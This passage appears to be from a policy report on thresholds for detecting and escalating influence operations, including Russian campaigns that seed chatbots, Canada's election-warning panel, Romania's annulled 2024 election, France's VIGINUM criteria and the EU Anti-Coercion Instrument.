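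Joining these entries depended on a generous reading of the fourth criterion. The actual link between them is a common adversary, which none of the three root causes covers. Gomez and colleagues placed the shared intent under "contextual", which they define by how people deploy AI systems and whom the systems affect. They acknowledge the gap and leave it to future work.

The time windows also cause problems, because the chain breaks if a new incident falls outside the window of the one before, and the criteria cannot reopen a window when new evidence emerges. Such evidence can take a long time to appear. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Germany publicly attributed Storm-1516's election campaign to Russia in December 2025, more than nine months after the vote.

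Meanwhile the group continued. OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026) describes Storm-1516 deepfakes of Raphaël Glucksmann, who hopes to run for president of France in 2027. On a strict reading, an assessor could add the French videos to the German ones only by finding an unbroken series of incidents between them, with gaps of no more than about three months, even though the same group made both.

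### Where the evidence came from

Three of the four incidents left no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and auditors found the connections. According to EDMO, a European observatory of online disinformation, a European intelligence service obtained Russian documents indicating that a GRU agent funded the fake news sites of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy with asylum in Russia. The Washington Post reported on the documents. In December 2024 the US Treasury described an operation, probably the same one, as directed and funded by the GRU.

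Dougan's choice of tools helps explain the missing signal. The AI Incident Database describes more than 160 fake news sites that he created with tools including ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 3. Using those two tools would normally leave records at OpenAI. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the network had over 300 sites and was running versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 on its own computers. Meta would therefore have had no prompts to examine.

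In Dark Clark, by contrast, the operators' own paperwork in ChatGPT revealed them. A system that relied only on developers' reports would have found Dark Clark and missed most of the GRU campaign. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore want an agreed channel between those who assess AI incidents and the institutions that already investigate hostile campaigns. Intelligence services may be reluctant to use it, because explaining how they know that two incidents are connected can expose a source.

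The documents and the Treasury's statement concern Dougan's operation, and do not show that the GRU paid for Doppelgänger, Matryoshka or the Pravda network. Other Russian bodies use similar methods. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) attributes thousands of fake sites and Wikipedia clones to the Social Design Agency, which has links to the Kremlin, and says they were meant to sway search engines and chatbots. If the four entries had two or three sponsors, they might still belong together as Russian campaigns, but "GRU-funded" would be the wrong label, and a government that responded only to the GRU would miss some of the operators.

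### The Pravda network

The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on sites that look independent, and writes almost nothing itself. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* summarises a March 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. NewsGuard counted about 150 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots it tested repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. The network can influence chatbots even if few people read its sites, as long as the software that gathers text for AI models collects its articles.

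Gomez and colleagues treat the damage as effectively irreversible, which is probably too pessimistic. A developer can block a known site, but once a model has learnt false claims, removing them may require retraining it, and no single body controls the training of all the affected models. However, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that chatbots often cited the network's sites. A chatbot that cites a web page has usually just found it through a search, and a developer can remove a site from search results much more easily than it can retrain a model. NewsGuard's figure doesn't separate claims learnt in training from those found through search.

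The network is also awkward to treat as an incident, because no single article among the 10,000 it publishes each day is important, and the harm did not occur on any particular day.

### Four causes of under-detection

Gomez and colleagues argue that a threshold depends on definitions of the harm and on data that shows when it has happened. An assessor can't measure a kind of harm that nobody has defined, and even a well-drafted threshold is useless if the person who must apply it doesn't have the data. They think this is why the law handles deaths and property damage better than manipulation. They identify four causes of under-detection, based on the test and their comparison of existing laws.

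The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm before a developer must report. But a developer often sees the danger without seeing the harm, because the harm happens outside its systems. Gomez and colleagues would drop the harm requirement where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Influence campaigns would rarely meet these conditions, since severe harm is seldom likely when a developer first notices them.

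**Assessing incidents one at a time.** A single Grok image might rate Level 2 or 3, but Gomez and colleagues thought millions of them could reach Level 4 or 5, though they rated the case lower in their test. SB 53 has no rule for assessing related incidents together. The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to include related patterns when they report a serious incident, but someone must first identify a serious incident.

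**Developers cannot apply some legal tests quickly.** To use the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what breaches each one, and work out what a breach would look like in its own data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but exclude a wide range of harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, but kills nobody and costs less than $1 billion.

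**Treating a standing condition as an event.** A standing condition is a continuing harm spread over many people, with no clear start or end and no single event. One example is the Pravda network's effect on chatbots. Another is possible psychosis or mania among ChatGPT users. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, show possible signs.

Better aggregation would not solve the last of these. Adding up the harm from a standing condition gives a large total, but the total is just as large the following week. The condition also constantly crosses borders, so it always meets the sixth criterion. The assessor can then either escalate it permanently, and people stop paying attention, or ignore it and miss the moment when it gets worse.

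### Watching for an abnormal change

Gomez and colleagues propose a solution from finance. Banks always lose some money to fraud and don't treat each stolen card as an emergency. They compare their losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. For AI, the signal to escalate would be an abnormal change in how common or severe a harm is, or in whom it affects.

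This requires three steps, in order. Companies must first agree on categories, as banks did when international rules standardised the types of loss they record. AI developers are still far from this. OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of users in a week. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential" (roughly, the potential for the chatbot to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions) and found a severe form in fewer than one in 1,000. Because the companies used different units and looked for different things, nobody can add the figures together or use them to say which company has the bigger problem.

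The second step is to measure the baseline continuously, since occasional studies can't show a sudden rise. The third is to set the tolerance. Until someone does this for the whole industry, each developer in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

Public databases are a poor substitute for measurement. Abraham, Chen and colleagues point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of recorded incidents depends partly on how widely people use AI, how slowly reports arrive and how interested the media are. They used the AI Incident Database alone to estimate whether incidents with self-driving cars were growing, declining or in some other phase, then compared the results with California's compulsory reports. The two had an agreement score of 0.062, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, experts who read the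 same records noticed changes that the statistics missed.

### An illustration with linked accounts

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose AI developers tell a national authority each month how many accounts they have newly linked to deceptive networks. In quiet times the average is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, so about two months in three fall between 35 and 45. Then a new operator starts work, and the developers find 4 of its accounts in the first month, 8 in the second, 12 in the third and so on, in addition to the usual 40.

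| Tolerance above the baseline | False alarms in quiet times | First alarm about the new operator | Operator's accounts found by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 accounts | About two a year | Month 2 (48 accounts) | 12 |
| 10 accounts | About one every four years | Month 3 (52 accounts) | 24 |
| 15 accounts | About one every 60 years | Month 4 (56 accounts) | 40 |

The false alarm rates are calculated for monthly counts that follow a normal distribution, and the alarm dates do not account for chance variation. A narrow tolerance gives the authority two extra months compared with the widest one, but leads to about two pointless investigations a year. That number is acceptable if an alarm means that an analyst spends a few days comparing accounts, but it would be far too high if every alarm led to a public warning.

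A patient operator can defeat this system. Suppose the authority chooses a tolerance of 10 and resets the baseline each month to the average of the previous twelve. An operator who adds one account to the monthly count every two months would raise it from 40 to 52 in two years. The baseline would also rise, staying only about three accounts behind. Chance variation would still cause an alarm about once a year, but each alarm would look like an isolated high count.

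With a baseline fixed at 40, the same operator would trigger an alarm after about 20 months, but ordinary growth in the number of chatbot users would eventually trigger one too. The authority could reduce both problems by counting deceptive accounts per million users and comparing each month's rate with rates from several years earlier as well as from the previous twelve months. It would also have to know when a developer had improved its detection tools, because better tools can find more deceptive accounts even when their number has not grown.

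Even a well-kept baseline measures only quantity. The three fake experts in the port campaign might need only one account, which would be lost in normal monthly variation. Tolerances suit campaigns that rely on volume, like the Pravda network's. To find a small campaign aimed at one decision, somebody still has to notice that the experts, the articles and the memo are part of the same effort.

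## Election warnings in Canada and an annulled vote in Romania

During general elections in Canada, a small panel of senior officials watches for such connections and may warn the public about them. Romania's Constitutional Court went much further in December 2024, when it annulled the first round of a presidential election because of many irregularities, assessed together. Both bodies could consider small acts together, but they had very different powers and asked for different evidence.

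### The Canadian threshold

Canada introduced its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol in 2019. It applied during the caretaker period, which usually runs from the dissolution of Parliament until a new government takes office. Ministers should avoid controversial decisions then, and they have an interest in the election result, so the protocol had five civil servants decide whether to issue a warning. They were the Clerk of the Privy Council (the head of the civil service), the prime minister's national security and intelligence adviser, and the most senior officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs.

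The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* allowed the panel to make a public announcement only if "an incident or an accumulation of incidents" threatened Canada's ability to have a free and fair election. Its members decided by consensus. They could consider how far the incidents undermined that ability, whether the incidents might damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials were in the information.

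The wording on accumulation makes this an aggregation rule, but a much looser one than DORA's rule for banks, with no minimum number of incidents and no requirement that they be linked. The panel could have counted a foreign forgery together with an unrelated hack by a Canadian, because both affected the same election. The panel also didn't need to know who was responsible. The directive made the impact on the election decisive because attribution might be impossible in the time available and foreign actors might work through domestic ones.

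The panel covered only the caretaker period. Anything earlier went through ordinary government channels, even if it was part of the same campaign. The port campaign would not have reached the panel, because a parliamentary vote on a lease isn't a general election.

Before any announcement, the panel had to inform the prime minister, the other major party leaders and Elections Canada, which runs the vote. All the leaders would receive the same briefing. The Clerk or the head of a security agency would then tell the public what had happened and how people could protect themselves.

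### Three elections without an announcement

The panel made no announcement during the 2019, 2021 or 2025 elections, as Wark notes in *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*. In March 2023, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the information shared with the panel had never reached the threshold in 2019 or 2021 (transcript, openparliament.ca, 2023).

Officials had always intended announcements to be rare, and in 2019 one told reporters they would be "a last resort", CJME reported. The possible triggers officials mentioned were blackmail of candidates, hacking of databases and deceptive material such as deepfake videos. Most of these are dramatic single acts, although the protocol also covered accumulations of incidents.

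The Government of Canada's *Keeping Canada's Election Free and Fair* explains that the threshold is "intentionally high" partly because an announcement could itself influence the election or help malicious actors. Suppose the panel announced, five days before a vote, that a foreign state was secretly promoting one candidate. The candidate would have little time to show that their own campaign was not involved. If the panel was wrong, it could not undo the mistake after polling day. Silence can also be unfair, because the candidate's opponents then face a foreign campaign that voters don't know about.

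After the 2019 election, some critics argued that any intervention would do more harm than good. But an independent review, summarised in the Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations*, recommended using the same model again, with its high threshold and decisions by consensus.

The threshold also concerned the election as a whole. At a parliamentary hearing recorded on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament asked whether the public should hear about interference in a single riding (constituency). Such interference might not threaten the national election, but it would matter a great deal to the riding's residents.

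Justice Marie-Josée Hogue, who led a public inquiry into foreign interference, called the threshold "very high" in the Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report* of January 2025, but did not recommend lowering it. She wanted the government to consider giving the panel less drastic options than a public announcement, for example when interference affected only one or a few ridings. She also recommended publishing how the panel reached its decisions and adding a respected outsider as a sixth member, because few Canadians knew the officials and some might associate them with the government of the day.

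Hogue also found that no federal body had a mandate to monitor the domestic online environment for foreign disinformation that might affect democratic institutions. During elections, a unit of the foreign ministry did this work, although it was not the unit's main purpose. This gap particularly affects judgments about accumulated incidents, because a panel can only add up the incidents that somebody has found.

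### The briefings of 2025

The Clerk responded in January 2025 with the Government of Canada's *Guidance for Panel members for the implementation of the Cabinet Directive*. It kept the threshold but added other measures for the panel to consider, such as informing a candidate, contacting a social media platform, approaching a foreign government or giving the public information without a formal announcement. During the campaign for the 28 April election, officials held five weekly briefings for journalists, the first such briefings in a federal election.

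In October 2025, the Government of Canada published its *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, an account of the panel's decisions. The report describes three operations that officials handled differently.

| Operation | Audience | What officials told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about Prime Minister Mark Carney on the Chinese platform WeChat | An estimated one to three million views | On 7 April they described the operation and attributed it to China |
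| Websites repeating Russian state media | Low engagement | On 7 April they described the usual tactics and actors, without naming the network |
| Harassment of Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate | Low engagement during the campaign | On 31 March they discussed the tactic in general; on 21 April they described Tay's case |

The WeChat articles came from Youli-Youmian, the platform's most popular news account, which Canadian intelligence linked to a Chinese Communist Party commission. Thirty smaller accounts spread them in coordination. Officials could not tell how many of the views came from Canada. Youli-Youmian had already targeted two other Canadian politicians, one in 2023 and one early in 2025. It had also boosted articles about Carney on 10 March, before the election period began. The panel's time window therefore covered only part of the account's activity, and the panel later advised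 its successors to track operations that begin before an election.

The Tay case shows how an accumulation of incidents can justify a limited notice. In December 2024, Chinese authorities offered a reward for Tay's arrest. At the end of the following March, the panel decided not to mention the online campaign against Tay by name, because it had little engagement and publicity might have spread it and invaded Tay's privacy. On 17 April, the panel concluded that the election was still free and fair, including in Tay's riding of Don Valley North, so an announcement under the protocol was not justified. But it decided that the public should be told "given the accumulation of incidents", and officials described the case at the next briefing.

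Engagement with the posts had stayed low throughout, so a measure of audience like the Breakout Scale would have given the panel little reason to change its mind. The panel changed its mind because of the repetition. Because of the delay, officials gave the notice on the last day of advance voting, when many people had already voted.

Michael Cooper, a Conservative member, questioned the fairness of the WeChat notice at a committee hearing recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #19 for Procedure and House Affairs*. He objected that officials had described Carney as a target although the articles mostly praised him. Nathalie Drouin, a member of the panel, replied that the posts were a mixture of positive and negative, and that officials reported facts without judging which posts were positive or negative.

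Cooper's point was reasonable, because voters would want to know whether a foreign state was helping a candidate or attacking him, and they could not learn this from the official description, "contrasting narratives". But officials who had to classify every article as favourable or hostile would have to make the kind of political judgement they wanted to avoid. Smaller notices reduce the harm a mistaken warning can do, but their wording can still favour one side.

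Generative AI played little part in the three operations. Before the election, the government's intelligence task force had judged China highly likely to use AI tools to interfere. Afterwards, it reported that it had seen no significant use of generative AI by hostile states against the election. A system that collected only AI incidents would probably have missed all three operations.

### A new directive

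In 2026, about fourteen months after Hogue's report, the Government of Canada announced a replacement for the protocol, the *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*. The directive makes the lesser measures permanent and adds a member from outside government to the panel. The panel had tried to recruit such a member in March 2025, but not all the party and Senate leaders it consulted agreed. The new directive lets the panel operate without an outside member if nobody is appointed.

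The new directive keeps a "high threshold" for a public announcement but replaces the phrase "accumulation of incidents" with "incident(s)" that undermine a free and fair election. The panel can probably still assess several incidents together, since the plural would make little sense otherwise. But the old wording made explicit that separate incidents could reach the threshold in combination, and a cautious panel may now feel less free to combine them.

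The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* lists factors that help the panel choose a response, including an incident's reach, scale, source and lifespan, how close it is to election day, and whether anyone has already debunked the false information. A rumour that journalists have disproved may need no official response, but it might need a quick one on the eve of the vote.

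Wark criticises the government for dropping the independent review that used to follow each election, such as the one in the Government of Canada's *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*. The panel will still publish its own report. But the decisions most worth reviewing are its decisions to say nothing, and its members are poorly placed to judge whether they overlooked a pattern.

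The lesser measures may also affect free expression. The old and new directives both state that the government should not use them to interfere with democratic debate. A public notice leaves the posts online for voters to judge, but a private conversation with a platform can have more effect on speech. In 2025 officials gave information to Meta and to Tencent, which owns WeChat, and encouraged platforms to enforce their terms of service, though they gave no direct instructions. If a company removes a lawful post after such a conversation, the person who wrote it and the public may not learn that the government was involved. Officials could reduce this risk by later publishing what they flagged and why.

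### How Romania annulled a vote

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom polls had largely overlooked, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out what happened next. (The Venice Commission is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.)

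- On 27 November two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the result, complaining of illegal campaign finance and deception of voters.
- On 28 November the court ordered a recount.
- On 2 December it confirmed the result and allowed the second round to go ahead on 8 December.
- On 4 December the authorities declassified notes from Romania's intelligence agencies.
- On 6 December the court annulled the election.

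The judges acted on their own initiative and unanimously cancelled the whole process, including votes already cast in the second round.

The notes came from the interior ministry's intelligence directorate, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, and the agency for secure government communications. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks of the campaign. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 but had done almost nothing before November. According to the notes, one TikTok user had paid about $381,000 to others who promoted Georgescu. The domestic service also reported more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The foreign service described Russia's record of hybrid operations against its neighbours, but the notes did not prove that Russia had organised the TikTok campaign.

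The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), the ruling, is ten pages long and names neither Georgescu nor Russia. The judges found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that broke electoral law and exploited social media algorithms. Campaign material had lacked the labels the law required. The candidate had declared a campaign budget of zero lei, which the judges found irreconcilable with the size of the campaign and with the intelligence notes. The candidate's greater visibility had also made the other candidates less visible.

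The judges concluded that these irregularities affected every stage of the election and had a "convergent effect" in undermining its democratic principles. They did not say that any one irregularity would have been enough to annul the vote. They linked the acts by the election they affected and largely by the candidate they helped, and did not require a common author. This avoids the difficulty of identifying who was responsible, but a candidate can benefit from acts by people he has no connection to. A hostile operator could even promote a candidate clumsily to get the result annulled.

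Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, summarises the ruling in English and at one point uses the term "vote rigging". That could mislead readers, because the judges objected to the way the campaign had influenced voters and did not find that anybody had altered or miscounted ballots.

### What investigators found later

Later that December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a governing party and rival of Georgescu, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping him. Influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and users filled the comments with Georgescu's name. The party acknowledged hiring a marketing firm but denied intending to promote Georgescu.

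This finding contradicted the simplest account of the campaign, in which a foreign state had organised everything that helped Georgescu. The influencers' posts may still have broken the rules on political advertising, and other people may have taken over a campaign that the party had paid for. But the finding shows that who benefits from an operation is unreliable evidence of who ran it.

Romania held a new election in May 2025, from which Georgescu was excluded, and Nicușor Dan won. In September 2025 Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu in connection with an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, which he denied. They also described a Russian online influence campaign around the annulled election. The charges concern alleged conduct after the vote, so they are not evidence that the December 2024 ruling was justified.

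### How much of the campaign used AI

Nobody has established how much of the campaign used AI. According to *Romania* (2024), an analysis from the Warsaw research institute OSW, the court objected to the use of "artificial intelligence" and other digital technologies. But the judges gave no example of an AI-generated video, image or text, and named no AI tool. There is specific evidence only for paid influencers, coordinated accounts and comments, and undeclared money, all of which can work without generative AI.

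TikTok's recommendation system is an AI system in the OECD's broad sense, because it uses data about users to decide what to show them. If the operators manipulated it into promoting Georgescu, AI helped to distribute the campaign even if people made every video. An authority that collected reports on AI incidents would then need a report from TikTok rather than from a chatbot developer. It would also have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary popularity, since the same system brings every successful TikTok video part of its audience.

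### The conditions for annulling an election

In January 2025 the Venice Commission published conditions for annulling an election, at the request of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. It declined to judge the Romanian ruling, but the ruling can be compared with those conditions.

| The Venice Commission's condition | The Romanian ruling |
|---|---|
| A court acts on its own initiative only in exceptional cases, under clear legal rules | The judges relied on a broad constitutional duty to oversee the election |
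| The people affected can submit views and evidence | The court opened the file and ruled on the same day; the ruling mentions no hearing |
| The decision precisely identifies the violations and the evidence | The judges described types of violation and the zero budget, but no specific posts, accounts or payments |
| Classified intelligence is not the only basis | The agencies' notes were public by then, but they were almost the only evidence |
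| The irregularities may have affected the result | The judges found that the campaign had distorted voters' choice, without estimating its effect |
| Annulment is a last resort | The judges cancelled the whole election without discussing a smaller remedy |

The court comes off worse in the comparison, although the notes were released only four days before the second round of voting. The Venice Commission also pointed out that the judges did not mention the specific provision on annulment in Romanian electoral law, which requires an application by a competitor.

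The Commission did, however, support the court's general approach to small acts. It accepted that many minor irregularities may together justify an annulment and wrote that judges must assess them "comprehensively". Their combined impact on the result matters more than the gravity of each one. The Commission also accepted that foreign interference, including through social media, can be as harmful as violations by candidates or officials.

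The Commission was more protective of campaign speech. It doubted that the content of a candidate's messages could justify an annulment, because political statements are normally protected as free expression unless they exceed limits such as the ban on hate speech. Success on social media is not a violation either, so a judge has to find that somebody broke a rule, for example on campaign finance or the labelling of advertisements. This reasoning casts doubt on the Romanian judges' argument about visibility, since any popular candidate attracts attention that might have gone to others.

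The legal scholars who criticised the ruling disagreed about how unusual it was. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it extreme and unprecedented in European constitutional history. Austria's Constitutional Court had annulled a presidential runoff in 2016, but that was because results were released early and postal votes were counted irregularly, with no evidence of intentional fraud. The Romanian case was new because it concerned the campaign. *The Annulment of the 2024 Romanian Presidential Election* (2025) places the decision between the court's duty to protect the constitution and judicial overreach.

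### Effects that nobody can count

Judges can often estimate the effect of a counting error. Losing 300 ballots could change the result in a district where the winner led by 200 votes, but not in one where the winner led by 5,000. No similar calculation exists for a TikTok campaign. A million views may include repeat views and views by people who already supported the candidate, disliked what they saw or could not vote.

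The Venice Commission therefore thought that requiring proof of an actual effect would set the threshold too high. It proposed requiring instead that the irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. The Commission listed Romania among the countries that appear to require an effect to be more likely than not. In Estonia and Serbia, among others, a possible effect is enough.

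A test of possible effect can be easy to meet in a close election. In the Romanian first round, fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second and third candidates, and only the top two could advance. Almost any campaign that reached a large audience might have changed who took second place. If judges annulled every close election that involved a deceptive campaign, foreign operators could easily get elections cancelled. To prevent this, the Commission requires significant violations as well as a possible effect, and asks whether annulment would do less harm than letting the result stand.

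A confidential report to an authority doesn't cancel anybody's vote, so it doesn't need as much proof as an annulment does. An operation's behaviour is a more useful basis for reporting than the number of people it has persuaded.

### VIGINUM's test of conduct

France has a test of this kind. VIGINUM, a government agency set up in July 2021, looks for foreign digital interference in material that is publicly available online. An operation qualifies if it meets four criteria:

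1. A foreign state or foreign non-state body is involved, directly or indirectly.
2. The operation spreads claims that are manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
3. The distribution is artificial or automated, massive and deliberate.
4. The operation could harm the fundamental interests of the nation.

None of these requires proof that anyone changed their mind or vote. The fourth concerns potential harm, and most evidence for the third comes from how accounts behave. For instance, analysts can check without interviewing voters whether hundreds of accounts posted the same text within minutes of each other.

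Because an operation must meet all four criteria, the test excludes much lawful speech, such as a French citizen sincerely repeating a false claim or a foreign newspaper openly publishing a harsh opinion. The second criterion is the most sensitive, because it requires a government agency to decide what is true. Limiting it to "manifestly" inaccurate or misleading claims reduces that danger but also excludes some covert operations. The WeChat articles about Carney came from an account linked to the Chinese state and were spread artificially, but they might not have met the second criterion, because praise for a politician is mostly opinion. The EU's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference would cover them more easily, since it concerns manipulative behaviour and does not require false content.

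The part of the Romanian campaign that the National Liberal Party paid for would not be reportable either, because it was domestic, unless investigators found that a foreign actor had taken it over. Deceptive domestic campaigns can do as much damage as foreign ones, but they are a matter for electoral law.

The port campaign meets some of the criteria better than others. The forged memo is plainly false, and control of a main port is arguably a fundamental national interest. The eleven articles have invented authors but correct figures, and a few hundred accounts may not amount to massive distribution. Nobody had identified a foreign sponsor by the time parliament postponed the vote. The campaign would therefore probably not meet VIGINUM's test in its early months, when a report would be most useful.

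An AI developer sees only its own customer's requests, so it would be able to judge even less. A reporting duty modelled on VIGINUM's test could require the developer to provide only evidence of coordinated deception, and leave the foreign link and the national interest to an agency that can investigate them.

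## Economic pressure: the EU anti-coercion law and covert campaigns on tariffs

Economic pressure usually presents the opposite problem to a covert election campaign. The state behind it is often obvious, because a threat works only if the target knows who made it, but its actions may be lawful. If the state whose company leases the port stops buying the coastal country's fish, it may be worried about disease, or it may want parliament to renew the lease. Unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty, it doesn't have to buy the fish or explain why it stopped.

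Tóthová and Engel list the economy among 13 areas in which hybrid threats occur, but no settled test distinguishes hostile pressure from ordinary trade policy. Toohey and Wagner (2025), in *Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database*, deliberately avoid the question by including a case if somebody with a stake in it has alleged coercion. They don't judge whether the measure was legal.

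### The Nicaragua ruling

In international law, the rule against intervention comes closest to prohibiting economic pressure. It forbids coercing a state in matters it may decide freely. In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the UN's main court, the ICJ (1986), called coercion the "very essence" of a prohibited intervention. The court gave the use of force as an obvious example but did not explain how much economic pressure, if any, would count as coercion.

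The United States stopped its economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% in 1983 and banned all trade on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful in themselves, but argued that together they "add up to a systematic violation" of the rule against intervention.

The judges rejected it in a single sentence without giving reasons. They may have thought that the measures were not coercive enough, or that economic pressure rarely counts as intervention. Their ruling covered only the measures "here complained of", so harsher measures could be judged differently.

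The ruling is more surprising because the judges found that the United States had intended to coerce Nicaragua by supporting the contras, a rebel force, and that even funding them was an intervention. The American government was therefore pressing Nicaragua to change its policies in two ways at once, but the judges assessed the trade measures separately from the support for the rebels. If they had treated both as one campaign, they might have found it harder to regard the trade ban as ordinary commercial policy.

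Nicaragua did win on the trade ban, but on a different ground, its 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with the United States. Either country could end the treaty with a year's notice, but the United States gave notice and imposed the ban on the same day. *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and Against Nicaragua*, the ICJ's own summary, records a vote of twelve to three that the ban broke the treaty. The judges did not think the sugar cut went far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, and they thought ending aid could do so only in exceptional circumstances. Without the treaty, Nicaragua would probably have lost on all three measures.

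### What the EU counts as economic coercion

The EU has since written its own definition of coercion into its anti-coercion law. According to the think tank CER, the law reflects lessons from Donald Trump's first administration and from Chinese pressure on individual member states, notably Lithuania. ECFR's *Tough trade*, written while the EU was preparing the law, describes how China went from making threats in 2020 to punishing European companies in 2021, and then to interfering with the EU market in its dispute with Lithuania.

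The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, defines economic coercion. It occurs when a non-EU country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act, and so interferes in the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or that state. An "act" can be an official statement of opinion, so a threat to stop buying a member state's wine unless its foreign ministry withdraws a press release could qualify.

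EU officials and governments must consider five factors when they apply the definition:

- the measure's intensity, severity, frequency, duration, breadth and magnitude, including the pressure it creates;
- whether the country is engaging in a pattern of interference against the EU, a member state or another non-EU country;
- how far the measure encroaches on an area of sovereignty;
- whether the country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised, such as protecting human rights or the environment;
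- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter by negotiation or through a court.

Two of the factors, frequency and the pattern of interference, allow the EU to consider small measures together, much as Nicaragua's lawyers wanted the judges to do. The second is especially broad because it covers what the country has done to other countries. If China had used similar restrictions against Australia, for instance, that could count in a case about Lithuania. The regulation sets no minimum number of measures and no time window.

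These factors are weaker than an aggregation rule, though. Under DORA, a bank can calculate whether three outages count as one major incident. The factors in the anti-coercion law only guide a judgement, and no clause requires several measures, each too small to qualify, to be assessed as one.

The preamble also requires coercion to have a sufficiently serious impact or, if it is still only a threat, to be a credible one. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* argues that even a licensing delay or discriminatory inspection with limited commercial impact may qualify if it is clearly linked to an attempt to force a policy change. The two positions are compatible if "impact" includes political pressure. For example, a week's delay at customs hardly affects the EU's total trade, but it could ruin a cargo of fresh fish and lead one coastal region to put pressure on its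 government.

The Nicaragua ruling still matters under the EU law. If the foreign measure breaks international law, the EU may respond with countermeasures that would otherwise break its own obligations. If the measure is coercive but lawful, the EU may respond only in ways its treaties already allow. The law's preamble relies on a 1970 UN declaration that states may not use economic measures to coerce one another. A government accused of coercion could reply that the judges in 1986 relied on the same declaration and still found no unlawful intervention in the American trade measures.

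### From a complaint to countermeasures

The procedure has several steps, and the EU's governments decide whether coercion exists before anyone decides how to respond.

| Step | Who acts | Normal time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Four months |
| Decide whether it is economic coercion | Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote | Eight to ten weeks |
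| Ask the country to stop, offer talks and assess whether a response is justified | Commission | Up to six months |
| Adopt a response | Commission, with a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
| Wait before the response applies | Commission sets the date | Up to three months |

If every step with a time limit took all the time normally allowed, about 15 months would pass between the start of the examination and the first countermeasure. The EU can move faster or extend some of the limits. Countermeasures may include restrictions on services or investment, but they must be proportionate and not exceed the injury the coercion caused.

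Giving the Commission information is much easier than getting a response. The Commission accepts substantiated information from any reliable source, including companies and trade unions, and must provide a secure tool for submitting it and a single point of contact. It must also protect sources' identities when necessary. A fish exporter could therefore report a suspicious customs delay in confidence without proving that it amounted to coercion. But the exporter has no duty to report the delay, and the Commission can decide not to open an examination.

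### Why the EU has not used it

The regulation has been in force since December 2023, but the EU had never used it as of October 2026, according to 中华网's *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国？* (2026). A month later, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) wrote in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the main question was whether member states could agree to use it.

There were plausible occasions to use the law. On 17 January 2026, Trump threatened a 10% tariff on eight NATO allies from 1 February, rising to 25% by June, unless Denmark gave up Greenland (Invezz, *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?*, 2026). This fits the law's definition of coercion unusually well, because Trump threatened a trade measure, named the dates and demanded a specific act from a member state on a matter central to its sovereignty.

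An American offer two months earlier is harder to classify. In *US Coercion and EU Responses*, Schild (2025) recounts how Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules and to its competition cases against companies such as Google. Negotiators routinely exchange concessions, and Lutnick offered to reduce existing tariffs rather than threatening new ones. But if the United States kept the tariffs in place to get the digital rules changed, it would be applying a trade measure to obtain a particular act.

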